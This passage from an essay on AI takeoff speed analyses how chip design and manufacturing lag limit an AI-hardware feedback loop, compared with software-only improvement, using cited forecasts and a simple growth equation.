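| Just starting | 30 months | 48 | 21 |

Four generations would ship within 21 months instead of 48, three of them within about ten weeks. Together they would amount to one turn of the loop, because AI running on older hardware would have helped to design them all. The newest of the four designs would tape out at month 3, and the first of the four chips would not ship until month 12. Someone watching only the launch dates might wrongly conclude that the loop was turning every month or so.

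The next turn of the loop would take another 21 months, so the loop could turn nearly seven times in 12 years instead of three. The burst of releases would happen only once, and the company would probably cancel or merge some of the chips, since few customers want three new generations in ten weeks.

Some writers expect AI to shorten the lag much further. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a research roadmap, concludes that traditional hardware design methods can't keep pace with AI, but that AI tools and reusable chip components could greatly shorten design time. Davidson and colleagues describe a rapid scenario in which software alone improves AI a millionfold or more within months. That AI then finds ways to build chips and factories much faster, so the hardware feedback loops are already quick when they begin.

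This is probably the best reply, because it disputes the assumption that the lag is fixed. In Ord's argument, too, growth can approach infinity if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero, but he expects very fast growth to end when the generation time can't fall any further. Chips would reach that point fairly early with today's factories, which take 8 to 12 weeks to turn a finished design into the first chips. With instant design and no testing, a turn of the chip loop would therefore take about as long as training a leading AI model does now.

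Making chips much faster would require new kinds of factory. Davidson and colleagues present making chips in a day as a theoretical possibility. In their rapid scenario, software improvements first make AI capable enough to redesign the factories. The feedback loop in which AI and chips improve each other therefore becomes fast only after AI has improved enormously without it. If AI has to become that capable through better chips instead, the first few rounds of improvement will each take as long as a chip program takes at the time.

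### Replies that need no new chips

Other arguments for a fast takeoff rely on extra computing power that doesn't require a shorter feedback lag. AI companies can move existing chips to their largest training runs, which requires no new designs but can't continue once the largest run has all the available chips. In 2023 Davidson estimated that the share of the world's computing power used in the largest run could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times, although he expected that only a 10- to 100-fold increase would still be possible by 2030. He assumed that this share would triple each year once companies and governments realised how valuable AI was.

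Companies can also buy more copies of the newest design. Nvidia sold about $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in their first quarter, so a finished chip can spread quickly. Very large orders take longer because someone has to build the data centers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing stock adds about a year between starting a project and using it. On recent trends OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

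New chip generations that engineers began developing years earlier will also keep arriving. If takeoff started in early 2027, Nvidia's planned releases of Rubin Ultra that year and Feynman in 2028 could give AI companies better hardware during it. A yearly release schedule helps because some improvement is always due soon. But the AI systems involved in the takeoff would have had little part in the main design of those chips, so their arrival wouldn't show that the feedback loop between AI and chip design was operating.

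The strongest argument for a fast takeoff does not depend on new chips, because an AI system that finds a better training method can use it on the computers it already has. In each of the past five years, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. The article also gives Davidson's March 2025 estimate that automated AI research would most likely compress three years of progress into one year, and could compress as many as ten.

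Chip development time has almost no bearing on such a loop while it lasts. To see this, add a software loop with no lag and strength s to the growth equation:

g = s + a·e^(−gL)

If s and a are both 1, software alone gives a growth rate of 1. Adding a chip loop with no lag would double the rate to 2, but a chip loop with a four-year lag raises it only to about 1.02. By the time the new chips arrive, AI has improved so much that the contribution of AI from four years earlier hardly matters.

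If the software loop is weak (s = 0.2), however, software alone doubles the level of AI every 3.5 years, and adding the same slow chip loop cuts that to 1.7 years. The feedback lag therefore matters most to people who doubt that software alone can sustain a takeoff.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two obstacles to rapid AI progress. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and each new model could take months to train. The paper concludes that these obstacles would slow progress, but that dramatically better AI could still follow within months. If computing power for experiments turns out to be the tighter limit, AI companies will need much more of it to sustain progress. They could get some by moving or buying existing chips, but any new architecture that depended on the latest AI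 would still take a full feedback lag to arrive.
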